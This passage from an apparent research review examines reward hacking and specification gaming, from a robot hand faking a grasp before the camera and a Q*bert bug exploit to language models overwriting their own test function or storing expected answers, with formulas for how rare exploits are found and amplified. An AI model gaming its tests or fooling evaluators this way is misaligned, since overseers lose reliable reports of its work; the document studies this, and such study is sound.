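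A less famous failure in the same experiment is better evidence of how widely the training searched. Some agents picked up the brick but did not stack it, because they would have stopped receiving the lifting reward before they began to receive the stacking reward, which was four times as large. A wide search would have found the larger reward, but the training settled on lifting. With better-designed rewards, the arm eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

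In a second robot case, the reward came from people's judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two clips of a policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward predictor to fit the answers, using the rule

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The policy then learned to earn predicted reward. For simulated robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimization, a method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The first clips came from an untrained policy acting at random.

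OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gives no figures for the case. It describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the behavior it reports doesn't require the policy to have represented an evaluator. The reward depended on what a person could see, and a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it. The false grasp was also easier, since the fingers never had to close on anything. Training could have reached it gradually, because a clip in which the hand overlapped the object a little more would have looked a little closer to success.

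Christiano and colleagues saw clearer signs of distance in the video game Pong. In one variation, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, because training took the policy into situations that the early clips had not covered. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence.

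The most impressive exploit by a learner without demonstrations used a bug in Q\*bert, an Atari game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained players for eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. They began with a neural network whose 1.7 million parameters were random. In each round they made 798 copies, added random noise to each copy's parameters, let each copy play a game, and formed the next network from a weighted average of the 50 best. The algorithm used only the total score of each game, not the timing of the points. In that respect, this is a better example of outcome reward than CoastRunners, although the score still included points picked up along the way.

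In one training run, the resulting player completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best earlier score was around 24,000. They add that the game's original developers did not know about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

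A random network would have been extremely unlikely to trigger the bug, since it first had to complete a level in a particular sequence. This is the strongest case so far of a learner ending up far from its initial policy. The last change to the policy may still have been small, because a policy that could complete the level may have triggered the bug by accident now and then. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how often that happened before training began to favor it.

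The trained policy often failed to reach the bug again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games, with identical parameters and up to 30 do-nothing actions at the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average of 263,242 is about what we would expect if it scored near a million in the other eight. A policy that chose its moves because they led to the bug should have coped better with such a small delay. This one behaved more like the boat with a fixed list of commands starting a little too far to the left, although it may also have lacked the skill to recover.

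The same algorithm did badly in other games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the policies it trained dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. In the racing game Enduro, they accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call both behaviors "easy-to-reach local optima". The algorithm was rewarded by the score in every game, yet it found a bug that people had missed for decades and usually failed to learn to surface for air. The local reading explains this contrast better. A large reward at the end was not enough unless small changes to the current policy led toward it.

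### Move 37 and the odds of a human playing it

Move 37 was also an unforeseen route, but it did not go against anyone's intentions. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go and rewarded it for winning, and the move helped it win. DeepMind (2026) recounts that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

Move 37 is also the only classic case with a number close to P₀. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its policy before reinforcement learning was therefore an imitation of human play, so Google's figure is also a rough estimate of how likely that policy was to play Move 37.

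However, the figure covers one move in one position, and a route through a game consists of many moves. It also doesn't mean a human couldn't have played the move. Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game had the same odds, according to Google, and it led to his only win of the match.

Search during play, as well as reinforcement learning, could have led AlphaGo from the human habit to the surprising move. AlphaGo examined possible continuations, estimated who would win from each and concentrated on the promising ones. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have received a very high value in this search to overcome its low probability as a human move. AlphaGo therefore chose by outcome because its designers had built in a procedure for doing so. Move 37 shows how well training and explicit search can work together, but it is poor evidence that outcome reward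 alone would produce such a search in a policy that lacked one.

### Leaving the demonstration in Montezuma's Revenge

In most of these cases the learner had no demonstrations, so it could not depart from one. An experiment with Montezuma's Revenge is more informative because the learner had one demonstration. In this Atari game the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances for each part, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

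Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got around the problem by changing where the agent started. They first recorded themselves playing, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Being novices, they reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play, less than a tenth of the high scores experts report.

The agent began its training near the end of the recording. In Salimans and Chen's illustration, it might first start in front of a key, where a single jump earns the reward. After it has learned the jump, it starts halfway up the ladder, then on the far side of the skull, then on the rope. In the actual experiment, 1,024 copies of the policy played in parallel from points close to the current starting point. Whenever at least 20 percent of them matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game,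 the starting point moved a little earlier. By the end of training, the agent was playing from the beginning without the recording.

The agent learned only from the game score and got no reward for copying the recording. It was trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Just before each start, the program replayed a short piece of the recording to fill the network's memory, but it left those moves out of the training data. If the agent found another way to get as many points from a given starting point, that counted as success.

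Salimans and Chen use a simpler problem, a walk along a cliff, to show why the starting points matter. At each of N positions, the agent chooses between one action that moves it forward and another that makes it fall. Only the far end carries a reward. A random agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get there once. If the agent starts one position from the end, and the starting point moves back each time it has mastered the rest, the total grows only with N². For 20 positions, that means a few hundred steps instead of roughly a million. The reward and the correct route are the same in both versions, but in the second, each new success requires only a little more than the agent can already do.

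The agent scored 74,500 after about 50 billion frames of play, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The best previous result in Salimans and Chen's comparison was 41,098, from an agent trained to reach the same situations as a player in a YouTube video, although they caution that the field had no standard way of comparing such scores. Much of the agent's game followed the demonstration, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used a trick that Salimans and Chen had not known about. About four and a half minutes into the sped-up video, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used the key to take a different route from the one it had been shown.

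Whether this was specification gaming depends on why the key came back. In their paper, Salimans and Chen call its return a feature of the game. In the notes to the released code, *atari reset*, the team calls it "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the console. The agent received the same points either way, but it exploited a bug that does not exist in the real game if the notes are right, and made legitimate use of a rule its trainers had missed if the paper is right.

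The route was unexpected and undemonstrated, but how improbable it was depends on the starting point. An untrained policy starting from the beginning of the game would essentially never have reached that room, waited long enough and used the second key. Starting just before that moment, with the rest of the game already learned, the agent may have needed only a small variation on what it was doing. It practiced such variations constantly, because its actions were partly random and it played at a different frame rate from the demonstration, so it could rarely reproduce the recording exactly.

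Salimans and Chen emphasize that the agent found solutions the demonstrator may not have considered. The agent had a complete, successful route but left it where another earned more reward. On the search reading, this experiment shows that outcome reward permits such departures. The result supports the claim that training on outcomes rewards results regardless of the route, and it is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only refines the behavior it is given.

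On the local reading, the important fact is how much help the agent needed to get that far. The reward for the first key was always there, but ordinary reinforcement learning hardly ever reached it. The recording put the agent near each success in turn, and the detour branched off from the demonstrated route. Popov and colleagues had seen the same effect with their robot arm. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack when attempts began at the normal start, but when they began at points along successful runs, it learned to stack from that reward alone in every training run.

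The local reading better explains the distance the agent covered, and the search reading describes its freedom at each point along the way. Deciding between them for the key itself would require knowing how often the policy picked up the second key before training began to favor it. If it did so in one game out of a hundred, ordinary reinforcement would be enough to explain the result, but Salimans and Chen don't report the rate. They also could not measure how consistent the method was, because each run took so much computation, and some runs never converged, according to OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018). The method failed on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

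The experiment gives little support to the bolder search reading, in which the trained policy itself looks for routes. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the policy's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. With random actions one percent of the time, it fell to 8,400. A delay at the start did little harm, and most of those games still reached the demonstrator's score. People also play worse under such disturbances, though Salimans and Chen had the impression that people are affected less. The low scores show that the policy could not reliably get back on course, but they don't prove that it lacked a goal, because it may just have been clumsy in a game where one slip can be fatal.

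Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports that a later method, Go-Explore, beat the scores of demonstration-based methods on the same game without using any human demonstrations. It also made large gains on Pitfall. The best results did use a little human knowledge of the games. A high-scoring route that one learning procedure can't reach may therefore be within reach of another, even when the game awards points in the same way.

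The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Unexpected? | Undemonstrated? | Improbable under the initial policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning robots | Yes | No demonstrations | No, less so than the expected route |
| Flipped Lego brick | Yes | No demonstrations | Not measured, probably only moderately |
| Hand before the camera | Yes | No demonstrations | Not measured, probably less so than a real grasp |
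| Q\*bert bug | Yes, even for the game's developers | No demonstrations | Almost certainly extreme |
| Move 37 | Yes | Very rare in human play | About 1 in 10,000 for the single move |
| Reappearing key | Yes | Yes | Extreme from the start of the game, unknown from nearby |

Most entries in the last column are judgments made after the fact. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and the same bias could make the flipped brick look easier to find by chance than it was.

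### Two evolutionary cases in which a route closed

Two more stories from Lehman and colleagues' collection come close to the test of blocking a route and letting training continue. Both involve selection without reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about what rewarding outcomes can do in general, but only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement.

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in midair. A change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn toward distant targets. Evolution then took five times as long, but the evolved networks still reached those targets. They moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot around by inertia, and they repeated this until the arm arrived.

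Here the selection process reached the same outcome by a new route after an accident blocked the old one, as the modest search reading predicts. The longer training time also fits the local reading, since a route further from the starting candidates should take longer to find. But evolution produced these networks with the motor already disabled, and nobody reports switching off the motor of a network that had learned to use it, so the story doesn't show that a finished network could change routes.

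In the second case, William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used the physicists' energy model as the score. The model had a fault that gave very low energy when all the atoms were at the same point in space, and the algorithm placed them there. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results also had very low energy and violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

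Closing a loophole can lead the search to another one, as in the carbon case, but other cases in the collection ended with the intended solution. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up walls. When the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls, as intended. What follows a patch seems to depend on which high-scoring route is then easiest to reach.

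### Why the lists give no rate

The lists of examples cannot show that learners usually find the loopholes in their rewards, because they include only loopholes that learners exploited. Calculating a rate would require dividing the number of loopholes exploited by the number available. The roughly 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues gathered give part of the first number, but the second is unknown and could be a hundred or a hundred thousand.

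The way people compile the lists makes this worse. Krakovna and colleagues combined existing lists with contributions from other researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody submits a story about an agent that failed to find a loophole, usually because the researchers don't know about the loophole either.

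Q\*bert is a rare case in which we can also see the training runs that missed the bug. The bug had been there for decades, and earlier learning algorithms had played the game without scoring anywhere near a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their method with a similar one from OpenAI, training each three times on the game for the equivalent of five hours. One of the six players averaged 263,242 and none of the others averaged more than 17,000, so apparently only one run learned to use the bug. This sample is too small to give a general rate either, but anyone who knows only the famous video would guess a much higher one.

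The lists also leave out exploits. Lehman and colleagues complain that researchers tend to treat exploits as a nuisance, fix them and don't publish them. Some exploits may also go unnoticed because the result looks like a proper solution. People spotted the flipped brick and the burning boat because both looked absurd on video. We therefore can't tell whether the lists overstate or understate how often learners exploit the loopholes they meet.

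The lists also select for surprise, which makes it harder to decide between the search and local readings. A case is included because its designers did not expect it, but as the spinning robots show, their surprise may not indicate how far the learner moved from its initial policy. Even a thousand unexpected routes would be compatible with either reading if most were close to the initial policy. To get a rate, researchers have to know about the loopholes before training starts, measure how often the initial policy exploits each one, and count the runs in which the learner exploits none.

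## How reward finds and amplifies a rare route

A route that starts out rare takes longer to reinforce for two reasons. It can't earn a reward until it turns up in a run, and its probability then has to grow until the policy takes it regularly. These two delays depend on the route's initial probability in different ways, and only the second depends on the reward.

### Discovery

Suppose the current policy follows a certain route with probability p in any one run, and the training program collects N runs before each update. One round of collecting and updating is a training step. The chance that a step includes the route at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to pN when pN is small. The average wait for the first success is therefore about

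1/(pN) training steps.

With N = 128, a route that the policy takes in 0.16 percent of runs should appear after about 5 steps, and a one-in-a-million route after about 7,800. The formula doesn't include the size of the reward, so a loophole worth a million points takes as long to turn up as a loophole worth one point. This is the best argument for the local reading.

The formula assumes that p stays the same during the wait, but training may lower it. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied language models learning mathematics from a reward for correct answers. Before training, the models occasionally wrote words such as "wait" or "perhaps", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Standard training suppressed these words where they were unlikely, because they also occurred in runs that failed.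 A route that begins with such a word can therefore become rarer before it has succeeded once.

If training ends before the policy first takes the route, the policy learns nothing about it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods never earned a reward on a task that the initial model never solved, although two of them trained for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on an easier version, which the initial model solved about 20 percent of the time.

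### Amplification

To see what happens after the first success, take a policy with only two routes, a rare one with probability p and a common one with probability 1 − p. A softmax policy gives each route a number, called a logit, and takes the route with a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. Let Δ be the reward of the rare route minus the reward of the common one. Plain policy gradient, the basic method of raising the probability of whatever scored well, changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. That effect is p(1 − p)Δ for the rare route and −p(1 − p)Δ for the common one. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of the rare route, so

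d/dt log( p / (1 − p) ) = 2p(1 − p)Δ,

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the size of each update. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version for any number of outcomes. The log of the ratio between outcomes i and j grows at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average.

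The factor p appears because a route affects an update only when a run follows it. At p = 0.001 the log-odds grow about 250 times more slowly than at p = 0.5, where growth is fastest. Climbing from a small starting p to even odds takes a time of roughly 1/(2pΔ). A plot of p during training would show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, even though the update rule stays the same throughout.

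Many language model developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which shortens the flat stretch. It collects a group of runs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. With two routes the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)), which is small when nearly every run takes the common route, so dividing by it makes the rare success count for more. The log-odds then grow at the rate 2√(p(1 − p)). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for the probability itself, whose speed changes from p²(1 − p)² to p^1.5(1 − p)^1.5. The time to reach even odds falls to about 1/√p.

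| Initial probability of the rare route | Time to even odds, plain policy gradient with Δ = 1 | Time to even odds, normalized within large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 32 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1,000 |

The normalized formula does not contain Δ. If nothing else in a group varies, a route that scores slightly better gets the same advantage as one that scores far better, so normalization can amplify a tiny bias in the reward. But the last column is too optimistic for very rare routes because it assumes groups large enough to include examples of them. In a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, however rare the route was. Most groups contain no success and give the policy no information about the route. For very rare routes, growth is therefore proportional to p again, and only about four times faster than under the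 plain method.

A rare route is harder to reinforce when a more common route also earns reward. Suppose a policy takes a decent route half the time for a reward of 0.5, takes an excellent route once in a thousand runs for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets nothing. The average reward is 0.251, so the decent route has an advantage of 0.249 and the excellent one 0.749. Multiplying each advantage by the route's probability, as in the result that Sinha and colleagues prove, gives 0.1245 for the decent route and 0.00075 for the excellent one, so training pushes the policy toward the decent route about 166 times as strongly. The excellent route could in principle recover, since the decent route's advantage disappears once the policy almost always takes it, but by then the policy takes the excellent route even less often, and a real training run may never sample it again. Rad and colleagues show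 that in their model, when several routes earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability ends up dominating.

### The optimum under a penalty for change

Developers often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, partly to stop it from drifting into nonsense. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy π₀, which is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trajectories τ that the new policy π produces. Training then aims for the policy that maximizes

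E[R(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(τ) is the reward of a trajectory, E is the average over the new policy's runs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z.

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that sets the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the sum of the probabilities at 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

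For the two routes, the penalty's optimum multiplies the initial odds p/(1 − p) by exp(Δ/β). The odds become even when

Δ = β log((1 − p)/p),

which is 6.9β for a route with probability 10⁻³ and 13.8β for one with probability 10⁻⁶. A route that is a thousand times rarer therefore needs only twice the reward advantage. If β is 0.1 and success is worth 1 more than failure, the optimal policy takes the one-in-a-thousand route about 96 percent of the time and the one-in-a-million route about 2 percent of the time.

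This penalizes rarity much less than the discovery formula does, where a route a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to appear. The optimum fits the search reading well because enough reward can outweigh almost any initial improbability. However, it describes where training would end up if it could use every possible trajectory, and real training uses only the ones it samples. A route with an initial probability of exactly zero stays at zero in both the optimum and the two-route model, but a softmax policy never assigns exactly zero, so the practical limit for a language model is usually how many runs the developers can afford.

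### Closeness as a number

These results suggest a way to make "close to existing behavior" precise. Training that lasts T steps draws NT runs in total, so it should come across a route about pNT times if p doesn't change. It can probably find a loophole in a single jump if pNT is at least about 1, and more reliably if pNT is much larger. Finding the loophole once may not be enough, though, because a single success may be too weak to start the growth.

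Closeness in this sense depends on the training budget as well as the policy. An experiment that draws 12,800 runs will very likely miss a one-in-a-million loophole, while a developer who draws a billion should see it about a thousand times. The local reading is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because testing a model a few thousand times before training can't reveal all the tricks that would appear in a few million training runs. The search reading, in turn, is right only if "whatever route works" is limited to routes the policy will try within the budget.

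### Planting a word

In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, which describes an experiment that measured how often a model used a loophole at first and how quickly that use grew. The experiment trained a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, on a weighted average of a task score and a bonus for using a word unrelated to the task. The prompt never mentioned the bonus, so the model could discover it only by happening to use the word. Each run lasted 100 training steps, with 128 responses per step.

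For the comparison of initial rates, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each experiment planted a different word.

| Planted word | Responses containing it before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

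The discovery formula predicts that even "Tuesday" would appear within about 5 steps, so nearly all of its delay came from amplification. From these initial rates, the two-route model predicts that plain policy gradient would take about 39 times as long to amplify "Tuesday" as "forgotten", and the normalized version about 8 times as long. The actual ratio was a little over 9. This is only a loose check, since a neural network has far more than two routes and the words differ in other ways. "Copper" fitted easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, but the network fitted in "Tuesday" by shifting toward stories with more iron, rivers and swords.

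Prime Intellect also tracked how much the bonus varied among responses to the same prompt. In every run where the word took over, the variation peaked within two steps of the moment the word became common, when between 34 and 58 percent of responses contained it. Under the formula, the log-odds grow fastest when 50 percent of responses contain the word.

The company concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" and that rare hacks are merely slow. The mathematics supports this in principle, but the rarest word in the experiment was not very rare. At 128 responses per step, a one-in-a-million word would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 steps. The low rates are also uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single response.

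A second set of experiments planted the word "silver" and varied how hard it was to do well on the actual task. The model had to write a short text that met several requirements, such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences.

| How the requirements counted | Task score during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
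| Only the easiest counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the task was hopeless or already solved. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the task score and the bonus. Each response provides very little information, roughly whether it was better or worse than the group's average. Differences in task score mostly decide which responses the update favors, but when all the responses score the same on the task, only the bonus distinguishes them. This also explains why a safeguard backfired. The team added a rule against using the letter "v", which any response containing "silver" would break. The rule made the task harder, the task score stopped improving, and the word spread anyway.

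Models are therefore most likely to come to rely on loopholes where honest improvement has stalled, even if the reward contains the same flaw everywhere. The order of the five settings is less certain, because the company gives one figure for each and doesn't say how much results would vary between runs.

### Why the initial rate is not enough

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva repeated their runs, and in *SimHack* (October 2026) they reported on 325 reinforcement learning runs using two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with more than 19.3 million attempts at programming problems in total. In most of the runs, the loophole was that the model could itself write run_tests(), the function that checked its solution. In the rest, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step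 at which at least half the attempts exploit the loophole.

Some policies that rarely hacked at first came to hack often much sooner than others that started with a higher rate. The timing also changed when the researchers kept the same initial policy but altered the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. It varied even between runs with identical settings, because the policy's early attempts depend on chance.

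One reason is that honest solutions compete with the hack. Suppose a policy hacks 1 percent of the time, and a hack earns as much as a correct program. If the policy also solves the problem honestly 5 percent of the time, a hack scores 0.94 above the average attempt. If it does so 80 percent of the time, a hack scores only 0.19 above average. At the same initial rate, each hack is therefore reinforced nearly five times as strongly on the harder problem. Hacking began earlier when the model trained on its easiest problems first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when the model has already learned the hack and produces few correct solutions to compete with it.

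Another reason is that a habit can spread between problems. In the two-route model, a route becomes more likely only when a run follows it. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a trick on one problem can make it more likely on another where the model has never tried it. In the runs with visible example tests, many of the programs that passed only the examples were honest but incorrect attempts. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. Deng and colleagues don't establish why, but storing answers works the same way on every problem, while incorrect algorithms fail in different ways. A trick that transfers may therefore be easier for training to reach than its rate on any single problem implies.

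With more attempts per problem, hacking began at an earlier training step, as the discovery formula predicts. If a policy hacks a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of including a hack, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. But a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as much experience as a step with 16, so the earlier onset doesn't show that hacking takes fewer attempts overall.

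The KL penalty can hardly have limited use of the loophole, because its strength β was 0.001 in most runs and passing the check was worth 3 points. Taken at face value, the formula for the optimum implies that a reward difference of that size could outweigh an initial probability of one in 10¹³⁰⁰. The extent of hacking in these runs depended instead on how soon the policy tried it and what it was competing with.

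To predict the onset, the researchers built a simulator, also called SimHack, that tracks the probabilities of hacking, solving and failing for each problem. It learns from a few real runs how outcomes on one problem change these probabilities on every problem. For setups it had not seen, its estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, while an estimate from five real runs of the same setup was off by 23.5 percent. The researchers then used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking set in 96.6 percent later with these than with four standard orderings. The simulator still takes initial behavior as an input, so its success is consistent with the local reading, provided that reading covers the whole course of training as well as the starting rate.

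### Stepping stones

Training can easily find a very unlikely route if it can learn the route in stages. Suppose a route requires six unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The full sequence then occurs once in a million runs, so with 128 runs per training step it would take about 7,800 steps to appear. If each choice brings its own reward, about 13 runs in the first step will make the first choice correctly. Once the policy has learned that choice, about 13 in 128 will make the second, and so on. The demonstration in Montezuma's Revenge provided these intermediate successes, or stepping stones, by letting the agent start near each reward.

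Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyze a learner that chooses a number, with some random variation, and gets an appreciable reward only if the number lands close to a target. Learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d², where d is the learner's starting distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective width. Starting 6 widths away instead of 4 makes learning take almost 9,000 times as long. When the reward instead improves steadily all the way to the target, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so starting a hundred times farther away makes little difference.

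Experiments with language models show the same contrast. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a model to produce a target that it initially produced about 0.5 percent of the time. The model failed to learn from a reward for the complete target, but a reward for partial progress raised its success rate to nearly 50 percent. Its initial rate was higher than that of "Tuesday", which did spread, so the initial rate alone does not determine whether a behavior spreads. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with programming tasks that the initial model never solved in many attempts. Training first rewarded the share of tests a program passed. After this warm-up the model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks outright, but that was enough for it to learn from a pure outcome reward, and success eventually rose to nearly 100 percent. These results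 bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what it could already do in many attempts.

According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mixture of easy and hard tasks can provide stepping stones that designers didn't plan, because skills from shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. If the gap in difficulty is too large, the policy gets almost no reward on the harder tasks for a long time and then improves abruptly.

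Opponents can supply them too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so nothing directly encouraged the agents to touch the boxes or ramps.

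At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the shelter and jump in. Only another 10 million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last strategy, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and the box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

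OpenAI says it did not know that the environment supported some of these strategies. Surfing would have been extremely unlikely in the first game, and it would have earned little reward before there were shelters to break into. Each team's progress changed which strategies earned the other team reward, so the game produced its own series of intermediate tasks.

Hide-and-seek also comes close to the test of blocking a learned route and letting training continue. The hiders took away the seekers' ramps, and the seekers found another way in, as the modest search reading predicts. Finding it took around 270 million games, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages together. The new route also drew on existing skills. The seekers already knew how to climb ramps, and both teams used the same neural network, which had been moving boxes for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues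 did not measure how often seekers surfed on boxes by accident before training began to favor it, so the size of the last step to surfing is unknown.

The progression also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers reduced the random variation between games, fewer stages appeared. When they updated the agents on batches of experience a quarter of the standard size or smaller, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away. The smaller-batch runs used the same rules and reward, so the reward alone did not determine which routes the agents would find.

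### Deceptive objectives

Intermediate steps help a learner only if they earn a reward, and some necessary steps lower the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they first have to push them further in. A reward for the distance between the fingers would teach a learner to keep pulling. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if improving the score on it leads to a dead end.

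They tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze, using an evolutionary algorithm to design the neural networks that steered them. In the ordinary version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. The maze had dead ends near the goal, so robots that drove into them scored well, while robots on the correct path first had to move away from the goal and scored badly. A second version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up far from where others had. As a control, a third version selected robots at random.

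The algorithm that rewarded closeness to the goal solved the harder of two mazes in 3 of 40 runs. It did no better than random selection, which ignored the robots' performance and solved the maze in 4 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39.

Closeness to the goal is an intermediate reward, so this isn't yet evidence against outcome reward. A score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else could not have led any robot into a dead end. But in a maze like this, it would have given no guidance until one robot reached the goal, because every robot would have scored 0. Until then, selection would have been random, as it was in the control.

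Outcome rewards can also mislead when several outcomes earn some reward. Vastola and colleagues added a small penalty for effort to their distant target, and without help their learner could settle on doing nothing, which they call "quitting". The improvement it could detect from its current behavior was to save effort. Popov's robot arm, which kept holding its brick and never stacked it, was in much the same position.

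The missing stepping stones may not look like steps toward the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) takes its evidence for this from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Users arrived at recognizable cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of these pictures usually looked like something else, and people had kept them for other reasons. When researchers later made the finished pictures the explicit target of the same algorithm, it could not effectively breed them again.

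Novelty search does not always reach a distant route. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could behave differently just by wandering off in new directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for the goal succeeded in 2. A loophole that lies beyond a stretch of worse scores may therefore go unexploited for a very long time, even if it scores higher than anything the policy has found. But a new starting point, an easier task or a change in an opponent's tactics can still give the policy a path to it.

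## Evidence that training settles on loopholes close to existing behavior

Several recent experiments can show that training missed a loophole, which the lists of classic cases can't, because the researchers knew about the loophole in advance and tracked two rewards. The policy learns from the observed reward, while the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. If the observed reward rises and the hidden reward doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the difference between them.

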